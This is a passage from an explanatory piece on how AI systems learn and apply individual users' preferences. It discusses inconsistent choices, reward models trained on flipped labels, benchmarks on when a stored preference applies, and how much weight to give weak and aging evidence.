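| Two and two | 15% | 24% |

### How much wavering matters

In random utility models, people's choices vary even when their preferences don't, so a developer could reasonably ask why inconsistent picks are a problem. A woman who prefers the shorter of two emails by a utility gap of 1.39 should still pick the longer one time in five. If she has no preference, the gap is zero, and a system that guesses which email to write for her does no harm. Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this argument. They agree that picking one answer over another in 75% of contexts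 can be a weak preference worth learning.

They object that such models do not separate random variation from variation caused by the wording of a question or the order of the drafts. If a site always words its question the same way, that wording affects every pick, and collecting more picks does not remove the effect.

Averaging works well against random mistakes when there is plenty of data. Wu reversed some of the labels in a public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank faster. For a small model, it halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and for a larger one, when about 33% were.

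The shrinking score gap is partly what the Bradley–Terry model should learn from noisier picks, though Wu presents it as damage that ordinary accuracy tests miss. If people pick one draft 90% of the time and a developer reverses 16% of the labels, the recorded share falls to 77% and the correct score gap falls from 2.20 to 1.22.

The effect was much worse when Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, which nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned. People probably waver most on such pairs, but even if they chose at random they would get about half of them right, so ordinary wavering should do less damage than reversing every label.

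A system personalised to one person has too few picks for averaging to help much, but it can also learn from what that person says they want. Stated preferences may be steadier than picks. In PRISM-X, 92% of returning participants still endorsed the preferences they had written down two years earlier. Written preferences can also include exceptions, which people can't express just by picking a draft.

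### When a preference applies

Suppose the system has correctly learned that the woman likes short emails. Then the host's mother dies, and the woman asks the chatbot to help her write to him. A blunt two-line email would hurt him. She still likes short emails, but her preference doesn't cover condolences.

In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested whether language models recognise such limits, using a benchmark of 1,227 pairs of situations. The two situations in a pair share a stored preference and a request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. In one example, the user drinks coffee only if it is single-origin and poured by hand, and wants advice on what to buy at a market. In the first situation, the user has plenty of credit on a wristband. In the second, the user has only enough for coffee from a self-service urn, and Claude Opus 5 said to skip the urn and visit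 a different coffee shop later.

The eight models did much better at choosing suitable replies than at writing them. When they chose from four prepared replies, seven of them used the preference 51 to 65 percentage points more often where it applied than where it did not. When they wrote their own replies, all eight used it in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs and handled both situations correctly in only 4% to 18%.

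A stricter instruction helped somewhat. GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both situations less often (54%, down from 71%), and its success rate rose from 18% to 27%. Checking whether a preference is relevant did not solve the problem. A taste in coffee, for example, is relevant to a coffee order regardless of what the user can afford, and one such check classified the preference as relevant to both situations in 98.6% of pairs.

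These success rates may somewhat understate how well the tested models do. AI models wrote the situations and judged the answers, and Lu and colleagues left out answers that offered two options without choosing between them, although some users would find such answers helpful. But the tested models received each preference as a plain statement, and inferring it from a few clicks would be harder.

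Real users do not always prefer answers that use what a system knows about them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* collected choices from 87 people. When the researchers told the models to use personal information where relevant, people preferred the personalised answer 38.7% of the time and the ordinary one 41.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. When they told the models to use it whenever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers had selected pairs in which personal information changed the answer substantially, so lighter use might be more popular.

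Systems can also apply a preference too narrowly. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that language models struggled to extend preferences to new situations. For example, the researchers expected a person who wants cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics to want eco-friendly cleaning products too. But the 100 users in the test were invented, and the researchers decided which further preferences followed. A real person might want eco-friendly cosmetics but buy the cheapest cleaning products.

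### Learning from weak evidence

A first pick should change a personal system only slightly. If *q* is 0.8 and the two emails start at even odds, one click makes it 80% likely that she leans towards the short email on that menu. But she may lean that way because the long one proposed another date. Suppose her leaning on any one menu matches her general taste in length 75% of the time. The probability that she likes short emails in general then rises from 50% to only 65%:

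0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65

Showing her the same menu again would help the system estimate how consistently she chooses. It would also give better evidence of which of the two emails she prefers, but no number of repeats could raise the probability that she likes short emails in general above 75%. Raising it further would require her picks from other menus. The system should therefore show mostly new menus and occasionally repeat one a few days later, with the emails in a new order and her earlier pick hidden.

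A developer cannot learn much about one person's consistency from a few repeats. With 20 repeats and 68% agreement, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. Repeats from many users would give a better estimate of how reliable picks are for each kind of request. Personal characteristics would be a poor substitute for repeats, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological measures explained little about who gave inconsistent ratings in the PluriHarms data.

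Repeats after different intervals can also help a developer decide how quickly the system should forget. If *s* is the share of leanings that have reversed between the two picks, then:

agreement = 1/2 + 1/2 × (2q − 1)² × (1 − 2s)

If a person picks the draft they lean towards with probability *q* = 0.8, and no leanings reverse, they will make the same choice twice 68% of the time. If agreement after a year is only 60%, about 22% of leanings have reversed, and old picks should count for less than new ones. If agreement is the same after a year as after a day, people's choices waver but their leanings have not changed, so giving old picks less weight only discards evidence.

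A common way for a system to forget old picks is to give each pick a half-life, after which it counts half as much. If a user makes one pick a week, a half-life of ten weeks limits the system's evidence to the equivalent of about 29 equally weighted picks. A half-life of two weeks lowers the limit to about 6, so her profile would change with her passing moods.

The system should store the kind of request with each pick, and apply a preference to other kinds of request only as far as the evidence supports. Suppose that in other users' records, length preferences match 70% of the time between refusals and invitations, but only 50% of the time between refusals and condolences. If the system assigns a 90% probability to a user liking short refusals, it should assign a 66% probability to her liking short invitations. For condolences, the probability should stay at 50%, because her picks among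 refusals provide no information about what length she prefers there.

She can set these limits herself if the system keeps her profile in words she can read and change. The system should present an entry such as "likes short emails when turning down invitations" as a guess and show the picks behind it, because Wu's participants often accepted a false account of their own choices. If she adds "but never for condolences", she gives the system a limit it might otherwise need a dozen picks to infer. If her later picks contradict what she wrote, the system can ask her which to follow.
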